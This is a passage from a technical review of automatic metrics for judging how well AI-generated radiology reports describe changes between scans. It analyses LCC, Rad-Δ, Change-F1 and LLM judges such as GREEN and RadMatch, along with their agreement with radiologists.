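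The average of 0.84 hides how poorly the final version does on worsening. A plain average of its three values would be 0.64, so the published figure must give much more weight to "stable", presumably because stable findings are far more common. If worsening and improving findings are equally common, their combined F1 is 0.50, and the share w of stable findings follows from

0.91w + 0.50(1 − w) = 0.84

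which gives a w of about 0.83. With that share, a system that called every finding stable would also have an F1 of 0.91 for "stable". Its weighted average would be about 0.75, even though it would never detect a change.

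## Scores that match each finding with its change

After a program extracts the changes from two reports, it needs rules for which statements to compare and how to treat those with no counterpart. Researchers have chosen different rules, so their scores detect different errors. Longitudinal Change Concordance (LCC) correctly gives the example pair a zero but doesn't penalise invented comparisons.

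### How LCC works

Maeng and colleagues designed LCC to measure how well a generated chest X-ray report reproduces the changes in the reference report. A pattern matcher first looks for words of comparison, and a report without any gets an empty list of findings. For every other report, the language model Gemma-4-31B lists each finding that the report compares with an earlier scan and gives it one of the five change labels. Fixed rules handle the remaining steps and leave out statements about tubes and other devices.

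For each change statement in the reference report, the program looks for a statement about the same finding in the generated report. If there are several, it prefers one with the same label, then one with the same general direction, then any other. Each generated statement can match only one reference statement. If the generated report has no unmatched statement left about that finding, the program records an omission.

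Each reference statement now has the radiologist's label, paired with either the model's label or an omission. LCC is the macro-F1 over these pairs. The fine version compares all five labels. The coarse version counts new findings as increased and resolved ones as decreased, which leaves three directions. If the radiologist's label for an effusion is "increased" and the model's is "new", the two match in the coarse version but not in the fine one.

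In the example pair, the radiologist's labels are "increased" for the effusion and "stable" for the atelectasis, and the model's labels are reversed. Neither finding has the right label, so both versions of LCC are 0. Temporal entity matching gives the same pair a perfect score.

### STRIVE and its reward

Maeng and colleagues introduced LCC together with STRIVE, which divides the work of writing a report among several models. Seven existing chest X-ray models read each film, and a language model combines their outputs to decide which findings are present. Another component decides how each finding has changed. It receives only the prior report, the time between the two studies and the estimated presence of each finding on both dates, not the films themselves. Another language model writes the report, then checks it and inserts any missing words that describe change.

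The researchers first trained the change component to reproduce labels taken from radiologists' reports. They also trained it on time-reversed copies of the cases, in which "new" became "resolved" and "increased" became "decreased". They then used reinforcement learning with this reward:

R = (F1 for detection + F1 for direction + F1 for exact label) / 3

Detection means giving a finding any of the five labels. Direction groups the labels the same way as coarse LCC. The table applies the formula to one finding whose correct label is "new".

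| Predicted label | Detection | Direction | Exact label | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| Increased | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.67 |
| Stable | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.33 |
| Decreased | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.33 |
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.00 |

Maeng and colleagues describe the reward as lowest for reversals, but for a single finding the formula scores a reversal the same as a false "stable" and higher than a missing label. Over a whole report, the result also depends on how they average F1 across findings. The reward gives partial credit for the right direction, but it may also train the component to guess instead of leaving a change out. This stage of training raised fine LCC from 0.259 to 0.283 and coarse LCC from 0.389 to 0.394, so it seems to have helped more with distinctions such as new versus increased than with direction.

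On the 2,058 test studies, STRIVE's final scores were 0.394 for coarse LCC and 0.283 for fine. All ten existing systems scored below 0.20 on both, and the best, the single-image model MedRAX, reached 0.193 and 0.128. The 95% confidence interval for STRIVE's coarse lead over MedRAX runs from 0.174 to 0.229. The interval is probably a little too narrow, though this hardly matters with a lead this large, because the researchers resampled studies instead of patients and the average test patient has nearly eight studies.

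When the researchers removed the change component, LCC fell sharply but general scores barely moved.

| Score | Full STRIVE | Without the change component |
|---|---|---|
| Coarse LCC | 0.394 | 0.148 |
| Fine LCC | 0.283 | 0.095 |
| RadGraph F1 | 0.270 | 0.260 |
| GREEN | 0.342 | 0.337 |
| RaTEScore | 0.582 | 0.582 |
| SembScore | 0.467 | 0.475 |

RaTEScore compares medical terms while allowing for synonyms, and SembScore compares numerical summaries of the CheXbert categories. The best evidence in LCC's favour is that it responds to something the general scores miss. From the last four rows alone, a developer would conclude that the change component was almost useless.

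### What guessing would score

The ten existing systems leave out between 71% and 87% of the changes in the reference reports. STRIVE leaves out 46%, or 83% without its change component. A low LCC can therefore mean that a system gets changes wrong or that it rarely mentions them. Working out what a system would score by guessing helps to distinguish these cases.

Suppose a model states a change for a share c of the reference statements, spread evenly over the labels, and picks each label at random according to its frequency in the test set. For a label with frequency f, its precision is f and its recall is c × f, which gives an F1 of 2cf / (1 + c). The frequencies add up to 1, so the average over K labels is

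expected LCC = 2c / (K × (1 + c))

where K is 3 for the coarse version and 5 for the fine one.

| System | Reference changes mentioned | Coarse LCC | Expected from guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten existing systems | 13–29% | 0.089–0.193 | 0.08–0.15 |
| STRIVE without the change component | 17% | 0.148 | 0.10 |
| STRIVE | 54% | 0.394 | 0.23 |

By this estimate, the existing systems do only slightly better than guessing, and part of STRIVE's lead comes from mentioning more changes. But STRIVE also scores well above what guessing would achieve at its coverage, so its labels must contain information about direction. The estimate is rough, since systems may leave out some kinds of change more than others.

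A program could guess a change for each of the 12 findings in every report without using any images. It would cover every reference statement and have an expected coarse LCC of 0.33, well above the scores of all ten existing systems. The extra guesses wouldn't lower its score, because LCC excludes statements about findings that the radiologist didn't compare.

An even simpler generator could label every finding "stable". Its F1 on the test set would be 0.81 for "stable" and zero for every other label, so its coarse LCC would be 0.81 / 3 = 0.27 and its fine LCC would be 0.81 / 5 = 0.16.

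| F1 by label | New | Increased | Stable | Decreased | Resolved | Fine LCC | Coarse LCC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always "unchanged" | 0 | 0 | 0.81 | 0 | 0 | 0.16 | 0.27 |
| MedRAX | 0.10 | 0.11 | 0.33 | 0.10 | 0 | 0.13 | 0.19 |
| STRIVE | 0.20 | 0.32 | 0.51 | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.28 | 0.39 |

This generator would never detect a change, but it would beat all ten existing systems on both versions of LCC. Maeng and colleagues chose a macro average so that "stable" would not dominate the score. The average does limit the score of a constant answer, but that answer still comes out ahead because the competing systems leave out most of the changes. Any table of LCC results should include the always-unchanged generator as a baseline. STRIVE would beat this baseline because its scores on the other four labels make up for its lower F1 on "stable".

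### Extra statements and wrong sides

In 668 of the 2,058 test studies, the reference report contains no change statement. Because LCC ignores extra change statements, a single-image model could invent a comparison in all 668 without lowering its LCC score.

LCC does not penalize a report for contradicting itself. A report might plausibly call an effusion "increased" in one sentence and "unchanged" in another, and LCC would count whichever agrees with the radiologist. In the extreme case, a model could match every reference statement and score 1 by calling each finding new, increased, stable, decreased and resolved, often enough to cover repeated mentions, though no real system writes like that.

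STRIVE benefits from this leniency because its consistency rule fills in "stable" by default, which raises the score if the radiologist also called the finding stable and leaves it unchanged if the radiologist made no comparison. The measured benefit of the whole consistency step is small, since coarse LCC is still 0.389 without it. The final editing step, which inserts a change word wherever one is missing, matters more. It raised coarse LCC from 0.338 to 0.394, which is higher than the 0.354 for the list of changes the report was supposed to express. One likely reason is that the report also contains change statements from other sources, such as an earlier draft, and LCC doesn't penalise superfluous ones. The comparison isn't exact, though, because the researchers scored the list directly but had to extract the changes from the report.

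The published example in which STRIVE called atelectasis improved, although the radiologist gave no direction of change for it, shows how much LCC can miss. The radiologist wrote that moderate to severe enlargement of the heart "persists" and that the contours of the mediastinum, the space between the lungs, were unchanged. STRIVE also described both as unchanged, so it should get full marks on LCC. The score would not reflect the supposed improvement or STRIVE's description of the enlargement as mild.

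Some of this leniency is reasonable, since an extra "stable" may well be true. The case for leniency is weaker for an extra "increased" or "resolved", because a radiologist would be more likely to mention a change. Penalising only extra statements of change like these would be a reasonable compromise.

LCC also doesn't require the correct side. The extractor records the side and region of each finding, but the matching rules ignore both, because Maeng and colleagues wanted to measure change separately from location. A new infiltrate in the right lung therefore matches a new infiltrate in the left. The problem is worse when a finding changes differently on the two sides. If the left effusion has increased and the right one has decreased, a model that reports the reverse makes two false statements but gets a perfect LCC for these findings. In the main test set of *CheXTemporal*, 258 of 1,497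 findings tracked between two films (17%) had changed in different directions in different regions.

Maeng and colleagues do not report checking the extractor against human labels or comparing LCC with radiologists' judgements. The extractor may also give STRIVE a slight advantage, because STRIVE's editing step inserts plain words such as "increased" and "stable", which are easier to label than a phrase like "minimal residual effusion".

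### Rad-Δ, a score that penalises invented changes

Rad-Δ, the brain MRI score by Patel and Liu, does penalise changes that appear only in the generated report. After extracting the findings, it pairs those in the two reports by their similarity:

similarity = ½ J(anatomy) + ½ J(words)

Here J is the number of words that two findings share, divided by the number of distinct words in the two combined. If either finding doesn't state an anatomy, the program uses only J(words). It chooses the one-to-one pairing with the highest total similarity and rejects pairs with a similarity below 0.3. Rewording a sentence often makes the extractor split one finding into two, so the program also compares a leftover finding with one in the other report that contains at least half of the leftover finding's words.

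The extractor gives each finding a probability for every change label. Rad-Δ adds together the probabilities of "stable" and of no statement about change, which leaves five classes. If pₖ and qₖ are the probabilities of class k in the reference and the generated report, a pair scores

agreement = 1 − ½ × Σ |pₖ − qₖ|

For example, suppose the extractor is 90% sure that the radiologist described worsening and 60% sure that the model did, with the remaining probability on no change in both cases. The agreement is then 1 − ½ × (0.3 + 0.3) = 0.7. A pair scores 0 if the extractor is confident that one report describes the finding as worsened and the other as improved. An unpaired finding also scores 0 if either report describes it as new, worsened, improved or resolved. The report's score is the average of these values, excluding pairs in which neither report mentions change.

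With confident labels, the example pair again scores 0. An invented "the effusion has increased" also lowers the score, whether the radiologist described the effusion without a comparison or didn't mention it. However, an invented "unchanged" does not lower the score. If the radiologist wrote only "small effusion", the two findings fall into the same class and score 1.

Patel and Liu merged the two classes because the extractor often switched between them when a report was rewritten. In validation tests on brain MRI, merging them improved the detection of errors written by a language model but slightly worsened the detection of scripted errors, such as deleting "stable". The merger makes sense for models that have a prior study. But "unchanged" is also the safest guess for a model that sees only a single image, so Rad-Δ is poor at detecting such a model's invented comparisons.

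Including the anatomy doesn't guarantee that paired findings are on the same side. "Left lower lobe" and "right lower lobe" share two of their four distinct words, so J(anatomy) is 0.5. If the other words are the same, the similarity is 0.75, well above the limit. The program would then pair a new infiltrate on the left with one on the right and give full credit. For the two effusions with reversed changes, pairing by side and pairing by direction can give the same total similarity, so the score could be 0 or 1 depending on which pairing the program happens to choose.

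### How well Rad-Δ detects false changes

Patel and Liu tested several scores on copies of reports that they had altered with either false changes or harmless rewording. In the table, 1 means that a score always ranks the faithful copy higher, 0.5 is chance, and anything lower means that it tends to rank the false copy higher. The reader test instead measured how well the scores separated generated reports that language models had judged correct from those judged incorrect.

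| Test | Rad-Δ | Best other score | Temporal Entity F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brain MRI, scripted edits | 0.85 | 0.66 | 0.45 |
| Brain MRI, edits written by a language model | 0.56 | 0.34 | 0.12 |
| Brain MRI, language-model readers | 0.87 | 0.59 | 0.55 |
| Chest X-ray, scripted edits | 0.85 | 0.87 | 0.40 |
| Chest X-ray, edits written by a language model | 0.83 | 0.49 | 0.20 |

Rad-Δ was best in four of the five tests. GREEN narrowly beat it on scripted chest X-ray edits, but takes 6.2 seconds per report, compared with 0.1 for Rad-Δ. Rad-Δ was barely better than chance on brain MRI edits written by a language model, which are probably closer to the variety of real reports than scripted word swaps are. It did somewhat better, at 0.66, on edits of this kind in reports from another source.

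A model can also reach a high average agreement while rarely reporting change. Patel and Liu therefore give separate results for reference reports with and without changes. Google's MedGemma-1.5-4B scored 0.988 on references without changes but recovered only 1.2% of the worsened findings. Even on references with changes, a copy of the prior report with its change words removed scored 0.351, not far below the 0.423 of BrainDiff, Patel and Liu's own system. The copy probably scored this well because many findings in those reports had stayed the same, and leaving out the comparison for an unchanged finding counts as agreement.

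Their other measure, the averaged Matthews correlation, avoids this problem because a constant answer scores 0. It compares the generated and reference reports on whether any finding is new, worsened, improved or resolved. The copied report scored 0.009 and BrainDiff 0.266. But the score doesn't depend on which finding changed. Both reports in the example pair contain one worsened finding and nothing new, improved or resolved, so they would count as identical. A tester needs both measures, the correlation to detect a model that always reports stability and the agreement to detect one that attaches the change to the wrong finding.

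The chest X-ray models Libra and MAIRA-2 scored 0.214 and 0.188 on MIMIC-CXR by the same correlation measure, so low scores aren't limited to brain MRI. At a second site, BrainDiff's score fell to 0.196, not significantly better than the 0.189 of a general model fine-tuned on the same reports.

Patel and Liu also used Rad-Δ's labels to train BrainDiff and to choose its final version, which could have favoured it in the comparison. To check, they repeated the scoring with labels from another language model. BrainDiff still came first, with a score of 0.264, and the ranking of the nine systems hardly changed. Radiologists have validated the change labels on chest X-ray reports, but not the pairing of findings or the final score. The readers in the brain MRI test were copies of Claude Opus 5.5, and a study with radiologists is planned.

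### A stricter score for chest CT

Tang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *CT-∆Bench*, developed a score for chest CT that checks sides and counts every unsupported change. A language model turns each report into a list of events, such as "increased: size of mediastinal lymph nodes". The program refuses to match two events if one is on the left and the other on the right, or if they are in different parts of the anatomy. It then matches events whose descriptions share enough words. With M for the number of matches, U for generated events without a match and O for reference events without a match, the score is

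Change-F1 = 2M / (2M + U + O)

The researchers also report the share of generated events that have no match (the "hallucination rate") and the share of matches that have the correct label ("change type accuracy").

Change-F1 doesn't depend on the direction of change. In the example pair, both findings match, so Change-F1 should be 1, and only the change type accuracy of 0 reveals the errors. The table compares each method's main score on a few typical errors.

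| Error in the generated report | LCC | Rad-Δ agreement | Change-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changes swapped between two findings | Detected | Detected | Missed |
| "Increased" left out | Detected | Detected | Detected |
| "Unchanged" left out | Detected | Missed | Detected |
| Invented "increased" | Missed | Detected | Detected |
| Invented "unchanged" | Missed | Missed | Detected |
| Right change on the wrong side | Missed | Can be missed | Detected |

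Change-F1 and change type accuracy together cover every row, but they are only as reliable as the reference. The underlying CT dataset has no reports written to compare two scans, so Tang and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Flash write comparison reports from the radiologists' separate reports on each scan. They instructed it to describe important additions in the later report as "newly documented". One published list of events includes emphysema and a fatty liver as new. These conditions usually develop slowly, so the earlier radiologist may not have mentioned them. In that case, a model that compared the scans correctly would lose points for not calling them new.

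Two physicians rated the correctness of the extracted events in 50 cases, giving an average of 4.83 out of 5. In 100 evaluations, they recorded an erroneous event three times and a missing important event three times. They worked from the reports, so they could not have noticed an old finding that the earlier report left out. They did not rate the matching or the final scores.

The results on CT are very poor. Without further training, none of five existing models exceeded a Change-F1 of 0.02 when given both scans directly. When each model first described the two scans separately and then compared its own reports, three exceeded 0.02, but the best reached only 0.061. DeltaMed, the system that Tang and colleagues trained for the task, reached 0.198. It missed 83% of the reference events, and 81% of the events it reported had no match. Among the matched events, 49% had the right label. Change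 type accuracy means little without these other figures because it covers only matched events. Another model, Merlin-RadLLaMA, had an accuracy of 100%, but it matched very few events and its Change-F1 was 0.003.

### Following a finding through several reports

LCC, Rad-Δ and Change-F1 each compare one generated report with one reference, so they can't check whether a series of generated reports gives a consistent history of the patient. *LUNGUAGE* (Moon, Choi and colleagues, 2026) presents a score designed to check this, LunguageScore, and a set of annotated chest X-ray reports.

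A radiologist may write "right opacity" in one report and "focal consolidation" in the next for the same patch in the lung. The annotation groups descriptions that refer to the same finding, so that a change in wording isn't mistaken for a change in the patient. It then divides each group into episodes, so that a pneumonia that clears and a new one a year later count as separate illnesses.

The *LUNGUAGE* project page gives the score for a pair of findings as a product:

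match = semantic similarity × temporal weight × structural similarity

Semantic similarity compares the meaning of the two descriptions. The temporal weight depends on whether they belong to the same study and the same episode. Structural similarity is a weighted sum over attributes such as location, severity and change, so a wrong direction of change lowers the score but doesn't reduce it to zero. If change had a fifth of the total weight and all other attributes matched, structural similarity would still be 0.8 when the direction was reversed. LunguageScore should detect the errors in the example pair, but it would probably penalise them much less than LCC does. It has a similar weakness with findings on the wrong side, because location is also just one of several attributes.

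The data for testing the score over time are limited. The first release of the dataset, in January 2026, has 1,473 annotated reports, but only 80 of them, from 10 patients, link findings across studies. Those patients had between 3 and 14 studies each, at intervals of 1 to 1,200 days. The version published in June 2026 has 186 linked reports. The project page describes LunguageScore as clinically validated and in line with radiologists' judgement, but gives no figures for its agreement with them on a series of reports. Deciding which descriptions refer to the same finding is also partly a matter of opinion. For the first release, Moon and colleagues divided the 10 patients among four physicians, each of whom worked alone, so it isn't clear how often two physicians would have agreed.

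## How well automatic scores agree with radiologists about comparison errors

Researchers have not published a test of whether LCC or Temporal Entity F1 agrees with radiologists about statements of change. They have tested other scores, mostly on chest X-ray reports in which radiologists counted the errors by type, but the results for comparison errors are weak. In the main test, from 2025, no score agreed significantly with the radiologists' counts of these errors. The clearest improvement since then is for unsupported comparisons, not omitted changes.

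### Rank correlation

In these tests, radiologists read each candidate (the report under test) next to the reference report and count its errors. The researchers then check whether candidates with higher scores have fewer errors, usually with Kendall's tau, which looks at the reports two at a time. Take three candidates for the same X-ray:

| Candidate | Errors | Score |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0.9 |
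| B | 1 | 0.4 |
| C | 3 | 0.6 |

A has a higher score and fewer errors than both B and C, as it should. But C has a higher score than B despite having more errors. Tau is the number of pairs in which score and errors rise together, minus the number in which one rises as the other falls, divided by the number of pairs:

tau = (1 − 2) / 3 = −0.33

A score that agreed perfectly with radiologists would get −1, and a score unrelated to the errors would get about 0. Many papers flip the sign so that higher is better.

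Two candidates often have the same number of errors, so the usual version, tau-b, adjusts for ties by dividing by the square root of (pairs with different scores × pairs with different error counts). Suppose the same candidates contain 0, 0 and 1 comparison errors. A and B are tied, and the score agrees with the error counts on one of the other two pairs and disagrees on the other, so tau-b is 0. If none of the three contained a comparison error, they would provide no information. This happens often with rare types of error.

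### ReXVal and its six categories

Feiyang Yu and colleagues introduced ReXVal in 2023, and later studies followed its design. It contains four candidate reports for each of 50 chest X-ray studies from MIMIC-CXR. Six radiologists counted the errors in all 200 reports, using six categories: a false finding, an omitted finding, a wrong location, a wrong severity, a comparison that is not in the reference report, and an omitted change.

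ReXVal is poorly suited to studying comparison errors, the last two of its six categories. *RadRef* (Schwartz, Ropp and colleagues, 2026) points out that its candidates are real reports about other patients, not the output of report generators. They were chosen because they scored well against the reference on one of four automatic scores. Any comparisons in them describe another patient's scans, and may be more or less common than in generated text. The set is also small. *RadMatch* (Corbière, Machado and colleagues, 2026) gives an average of 1.64 errors per candidate, or about 330 in total, across all six categories.

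### How a language-model judge works

The ReXVal categories became the instructions for language-model judges. The best known is GREEN, from 2024. Bologna, Wilkens and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Better Aligned LLM Judges for Radiology Report Evaluation*, reproduce its prompt, which gives the model both reports and the six categories. The model has to explain its assessment, count the significant and insignificant errors in each category, and list the findings on which the reports match. A formula then turns the counts into a score:

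GREEN = matched findings / (matched findings + significant errors)

CheXprompt, a judge based on GPT models, uses the same division and calls the last two categories false positive and false negative comparisons.

A judge of this kind can match "smaller" with "decreased" and link each word to its finding, so it avoids the main weaknesses of word matching. But it also lacks a category for the wrong direction of change. In the example pair, it could record the growing effusion as an omitted change, an unsupported "unchanged", or both, and the atelectasis as an unsupported "increased". If it counts both findings as matched, the score is 2/4 = 0.50 with two significant errors and 2/5 = 0.40 with three. If it classifies the errors as insignificant, the score is 1.

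The prompt also tells the model to evaluate only findings that appear in both reports, although two of its categories are for findings that appear in just one. A model that followed this instruction literally could overlook "stable cardiomegaly" when the radiologist had not mentioned the heart.

### RadEval's expert set

Xu and colleagues released a larger set with the RadEval toolkit in 2025. It covers 208 studies from MIMIC-CXR, CheXpert Plus and ReXGradient-160K, 148 with findings sections and 60 with impressions. CheXagent, the CheXpert-Plus model and MAIRA-2 each generated one candidate per study, for a total of 624. Radiologists sorted the errors into the ReXVal categories and a seventh for unclear writing, and marked each error as clinically significant or insignificant.

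The researchers tested nine scores, comparing only candidates for the same study. The table gives the best result in each category of significant error. A more negative correlation is better, and an interval that includes zero means the result is not statistically significant.

| Error category | Best score | Correlation | 95% interval | Studies used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Omitted finding | SRR-BERT | −0.512 | −0.625 to −0.390 | 91 |
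| Unclear writing | RadCliQ | −0.350 | −0.560 to −0.140 | 35 |
| Spurious comparison | BERTScore | −0.153 | −0.300 to 0.001 | 81 |
| Omitted change | BLEU | −0.127 | −0.335 to 0.099 | 37 |
| False finding | GREEN | −0.082 | −0.198 to 0.030 | 134 |
| Wrong location | BERTScore | −0.068 | −0.213 to 0.079 | 80 |
| Wrong severity | RadEvalBERTScore | −0.033 | −0.223 to 0.160 | 56 |

SRR-BERT compares 55 labels extracted from each report, and RadCliQ combines several other scores to predict the number of errors. RadEvalBERTScore compares meaning using a language model trained on radiology reports.

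No automatic score agreed significantly with radiologists in either comparison category. BLEU ranked first for omitted changes, but probably by luck, since it only counts shared word sequences. GREEN has a category for this error, yet its agreement with radiologists was −0.066, with an interval from −0.241 to 0.113.

The results for false findings, wrong locations and wrong severities are even closer to zero than those for comparison errors, so comparison errors are not unusually hard for these scores. The results are weak partly because the test compares a single score for the whole report with the count of one type of error. A candidate report whose only fault is one spurious comparison should score better overall than one with a correct comparison and three missed findings. GREEN's own count of spurious comparisons might agree with the radiologists much better than its overall score does,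 but this test doesn't use that count.

The results are also uncertain because there are few errors. Corbière and colleagues explain that RadEval's scripts leave out a study if the score under test gives its three candidates the same value. The number of studies also changes with the error category, so the scripts must also be leaving out studies where the radiologists' counts don't differ usefully. This left 81 of the 208 studies for spurious comparisons. For omitted changes, it left 65 with GREEN and 37 with BLEU, presumably because BLEU often gives all three candidates a zero. With 37 studies, a correlation would have to be stronger than about −0.2 to be significant, so the test could easily miss modest agreement. However, picking the best of nine scores favours lucky results.

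The number of comparison errors in the set is unclear. Xu and colleagues mention over 450 labels for significant errors of all types. Corbière and colleagues report 3.94 significant errors per candidate, which would be about 2,460 in total. The two figures must be counts of different things, and neither paper gives a total for comparison errors.

The set probably also contains few of the errors that longitudinal models make when they misread a real earlier scan. CheXagent and the CheXpert-Plus model do not use earlier scans, and MAIRA-2 may not have received any. If so, the set mostly tests whether scores can detect invented comparisons.

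### Temporal Entity F1 and the length of reports

*Can Jev Judge Radiology Reports?* (Huang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) has since tested Temporal Entity F1, which was not among those nine scores, on the same 624 candidates. It compared the score with the radiologists' total error counts, not their counts of comparison errors. This paper and the 2026 results below reverse the sign, so positive numbers mean agreement with the radiologists.

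| Measure | All errors | Significant errors |
|---|---|---|
| Temporal Entity F1 | 0.257 | 0.283 |
| Number of findings | 0.261 | 0.209 |
| GREEN | 0.180 | 0.193 |
| RadCliQ | 0.143 | 0.134 |
| BERTScore | 0.034 | 0.039 |

Of the 17 standard score variants in the study, Temporal Entity F1 came first in both columns, which is surprising because it only matches words of change. The score in the second row may help explain this, since it does about as well on total errors by only counting the findings in the two reports, without checking whether any are correct.

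Unlike the RadEval table above, this test compares candidates across different patients. Long reports on very sick patients have more room for errors than short reports on healthy ones. They are also more likely to contain words of change, so they are less likely to get the full mark that Temporal Entity F1 gives when neither the candidate nor the reference report has any. Low scores may therefore reflect long, complicated cases. Comparing candidates for the same patient would help settle this, but the study doesn't report such a comparison for Temporal Entity F1.

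Other scores benefit from the same effect. On ReXVal, Schwartz and colleagues found that the length of a candidate report correlated at 0.546 with its number of errors. On the RadEval set, Corbière and colleagues found that word count alone correlated at 0.24 with significant errors, compared with 0.19 for GREEN. A respectable correlation with total errors is therefore no evidence that a score detects false statements of change.

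### Judges and test sets from 2026

Bologna and colleagues compared a judge's count for each type of error with the radiologists' count for that type, a comparison missing from the RadEval table. They used the findings sections of the RadEval set and several judges, including GREEN and their own VERT, which adds a request for an overall score to GREEN's instructions. The correlations were 0.52 to 0.59 for false and missing findings, and 0.26 to 0.47 for the four rarer categories, which include both kinds of comparison error. They give no separate figures for comparison errors in the text, reporting only that VERT did slightly better than GREEN on omitted changes. These results are much more encouraging than those from 2025, and I think this is the fairest test of a judge so far. But the correlations appear to be calculated across reports from different patients, so report length may account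 for part of the agreement.

RadMatch, a system by Corbière and colleagues, uses a language model to extract each finding, along with any stated change, and then pair the findings in the two reports. Rules and the model together grade the differences. If one report describes a finding as stable, improving or resolved and the other describes it as worsening or new, the difference is major and counts as an error. Both findings in the example pair differ in this way, so RadMatch should count two errors.

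RadMatch treats most other differences in comparison as minor and doesn't count them as errors. A candidate report can therefore describe a shrinking effusion as stable, or add "unchanged" where the radiologist made no comparison, without raising its error count. However, an invented "increased" is a major difference for findings that doctors follow by size, such as an effusion.

When the researchers repeated the RadEval test by category, RadMatch agreed significantly with the radiologists on spurious comparisons, but no score did on omitted changes. The paper doesn't report the correlation for either category, and it describes RadMatch's lead over other scores as mostly small.

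The same paper introduces MetricEval-BodyCT, a test set of 100 CT studies, half of the chest and half of the abdomen and pelvis. Claude Opus 4.8 wrote three versions of each report with up to seven planned errors, and two radiologists read each version. This set has separate results for comparison errors:

| Compared with a radiologist's count | Comparison errors | Hallucinated findings |
|---|---|---|
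| Another radiologist | 0.42 | 0.82 |
| RadFact | 0.12 | 0.22 |
| CRIMSON | 0.11 | 0.44 |
| GREEN | 0.03 | 0.16 |
| RadMatch | 0.00 | 0.63 |

RadFact checks whether each statement in one report has support in the other, and CRIMSON weights errors by their clinical importance. RadMatch was the best score for hallucinated findings but had no correlation with comparison errors. This test again used whole-report scores, and 57% of the errors the radiologists recorded were hallucinations, so a count of all errors mostly reflects hallucinations. RadMatch stores a separate grade for each comparison, but the researchers did not test those grades against the radiologists' counts.

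The first row, which shows how well the two radiologists agreed with each other, may matter more than the scores. They agreed less about comparison errors than about any other category, and the interval for their agreement runs from −0.02 to 0.69. Only 8 of the 100 studies had versions that differed in the number of comparison errors, which is far too few to rank the scores and too few to tell whether radiologists really disagree about comparisons or whether these cases were unusual.

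Tests with planted errors could avoid the shortage, but they often leave out comparisons. Huang and colleagues tested their judge on 8,723 sentences with 11 types of planted errors, from false negations to typing mistakes. None of the 11 types was a false comparison, although the judge's longer set of questions includes an option for misstating a change since a prior study.

### Scores that react to writing style

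Hospitals phrase reports differently, which can change a score even when the errors stay the same. *ReXamine-Global* (Banerjee, Saenz and colleagues, 2024) measured this effect with 240 chest X-ray reports from hospitals in six countries. GPT-4 rewrote each report in the style of MIMIC-CXR, keeping its content, and then added a few errors to make a candidate report. The researchers scored each candidate against both the original report and the rewritten one. Since these two references should have the same content, a good scoring method would give nearly the same score with either.

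Six of the seven scores changed significantly at every hospital when the reference matched the candidate's style. For the Australian reports, the average BERTScore rose from 0.47 to 0.87, and BLEU-2 rose from 0.23 to 0.70. The seventh score, a version of FineRadScore in which GPT-4 counts the lines that need correction, did not change significantly.

Comparing the scores with physicians' error counts gives similar results. With the original references, FineRadScore's rank correlation with those counts ranged from 0.34 to 0.60 across hospitals. Each of the other scores had a negative correlation at one or more hospitals, where it tended to rate worse reports higher. Matching the style raised FineRadScore's correlation at five of the six hospitals, so even a language-model judge may rank reports less reliably when the writing is unfamiliar.

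The physicians' categories included both types of comparison error, but the study does not report separate results for them. The instructions to GPT-4 did not ask for false comparisons, but one candidate report contains one. The original report is a single sentence about thickening around the airways, which probably represents bronchitis. In the candidate, GPT-4 moved the thickening from the lower to the middle part of the region and added that there were no significant changes from earlier examinations. It may have taken this phrase from the sample report it had to imitate, which describes a heart as stable compared with prior examinations.

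The physicians counted one error in this candidate, although the wrong position and the invented comparison should make two. Whichever they left out, their counts are not a perfect standard either. If physicians sometimes overlook an unsupported "no significant changes", a judge that catches every one will appear to agree with them less.

### What a judge can't learn from two reports

A judge that is given only the generated report and the radiologist's reference report can't tell an invented comparison from a true one that the radiologist left out. Corbière and colleagues acknowledge that RadMatch has the same problem with findings, because it treats any finding the reference report doesn't mention as absent. The problem is probably worse for comparisons, because radiologists make many that they don't report.

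The opposite problem arises when the reference contains a comparison that the model could not have made. If the radiologist writes that a nodule has grown since a film from two years ago, a judge will penalize a model that received only last week's film for omitting the change. It will also give full credit to a single-image model that correctly guesses "increased". It would help in both cases if the judge's prompt listed the prior studies the model received, but GREEN's prompt has no place for this information.

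A judge also cannot detect a change that both reports miss. If an effusion has grown and neither the radiologist nor the model noticed, the reports agree and the score is high.

Better agreement with radiologists would not solve these problems, because the radiologists in these studies worked from much the same information as the automatic scores use. The radiologists who annotated MetricEval-BodyCT and the physicians in *ReXamine-Global* compared each candidate report with its reference report. A judge could match their error counts exactly and still mark a true comparison as an error. Schwartz and colleagues score a report against the X-ray instead of a reference report, but their method checks only which findings are present on the current film, not how they have changed.

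## Checking a stated change against the images

When a hospital uses a report generator, there is no reference report, so a check has to start from the two images. Such a check could also show whether an extra "unchanged" is true or invented, which comparing two texts can't do. But it depends on a program that can reliably detect change. On chest X-rays, the best programs identify the right direction of change in about two-thirds of cases on the usual test, and in about half when radiologists have set the answers from the images alone.

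### From a statement to a flag

A checker first uses an extractor to turn each change statement into a finding, a location and a direction. An image classifier then receives both films and the name of the finding, and gives a probability for each direction of change. If the most probable direction differs from the stated one, the checker flags the statement.

In the example pair, if a classifier labels the effusion as growing and the atelectasis as stable, its output would contradict both generated statements. The checker would then flag them before any radiologist had written a report.

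The classifier also makes mistakes. If it misjudges a finding that the report describes correctly, the checker raises a false alarm. If it makes the same mistake as the report, the checker misses the error. Suppose a generator makes 1,000 change statements, 200 of them false. The classifier picks the correct direction out of three 65% of the time, and its errors are split evenly between the other two.

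| Statements | Flagged | Passed |
|---|---|---|
| 800 true | 280 | 520 |
| 200 false | 165 | 35 |

The checker flags a true statement whenever the classifier is wrong, which happens for 35% of the 800 true statements. It passes a false statement only when the classifier picks the same wrong direction, which happens for 17.5% of the 200 false statements. It therefore catches 165 of the false statements, but only 37% of its 445 flags are correct. With a classifier that was right 90% of the time, 190 of 270 flags (70%) would be correct.

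The example probably undercounts misses, because it treats the generator's and the classifier's errors as independent. Both may label a subtle change "stable", for instance. If the classifier's mistakes on the false statements always matched the report's, the checker would miss 70 of them instead of 35.

### MS-CXR-T from 2023 to 2026

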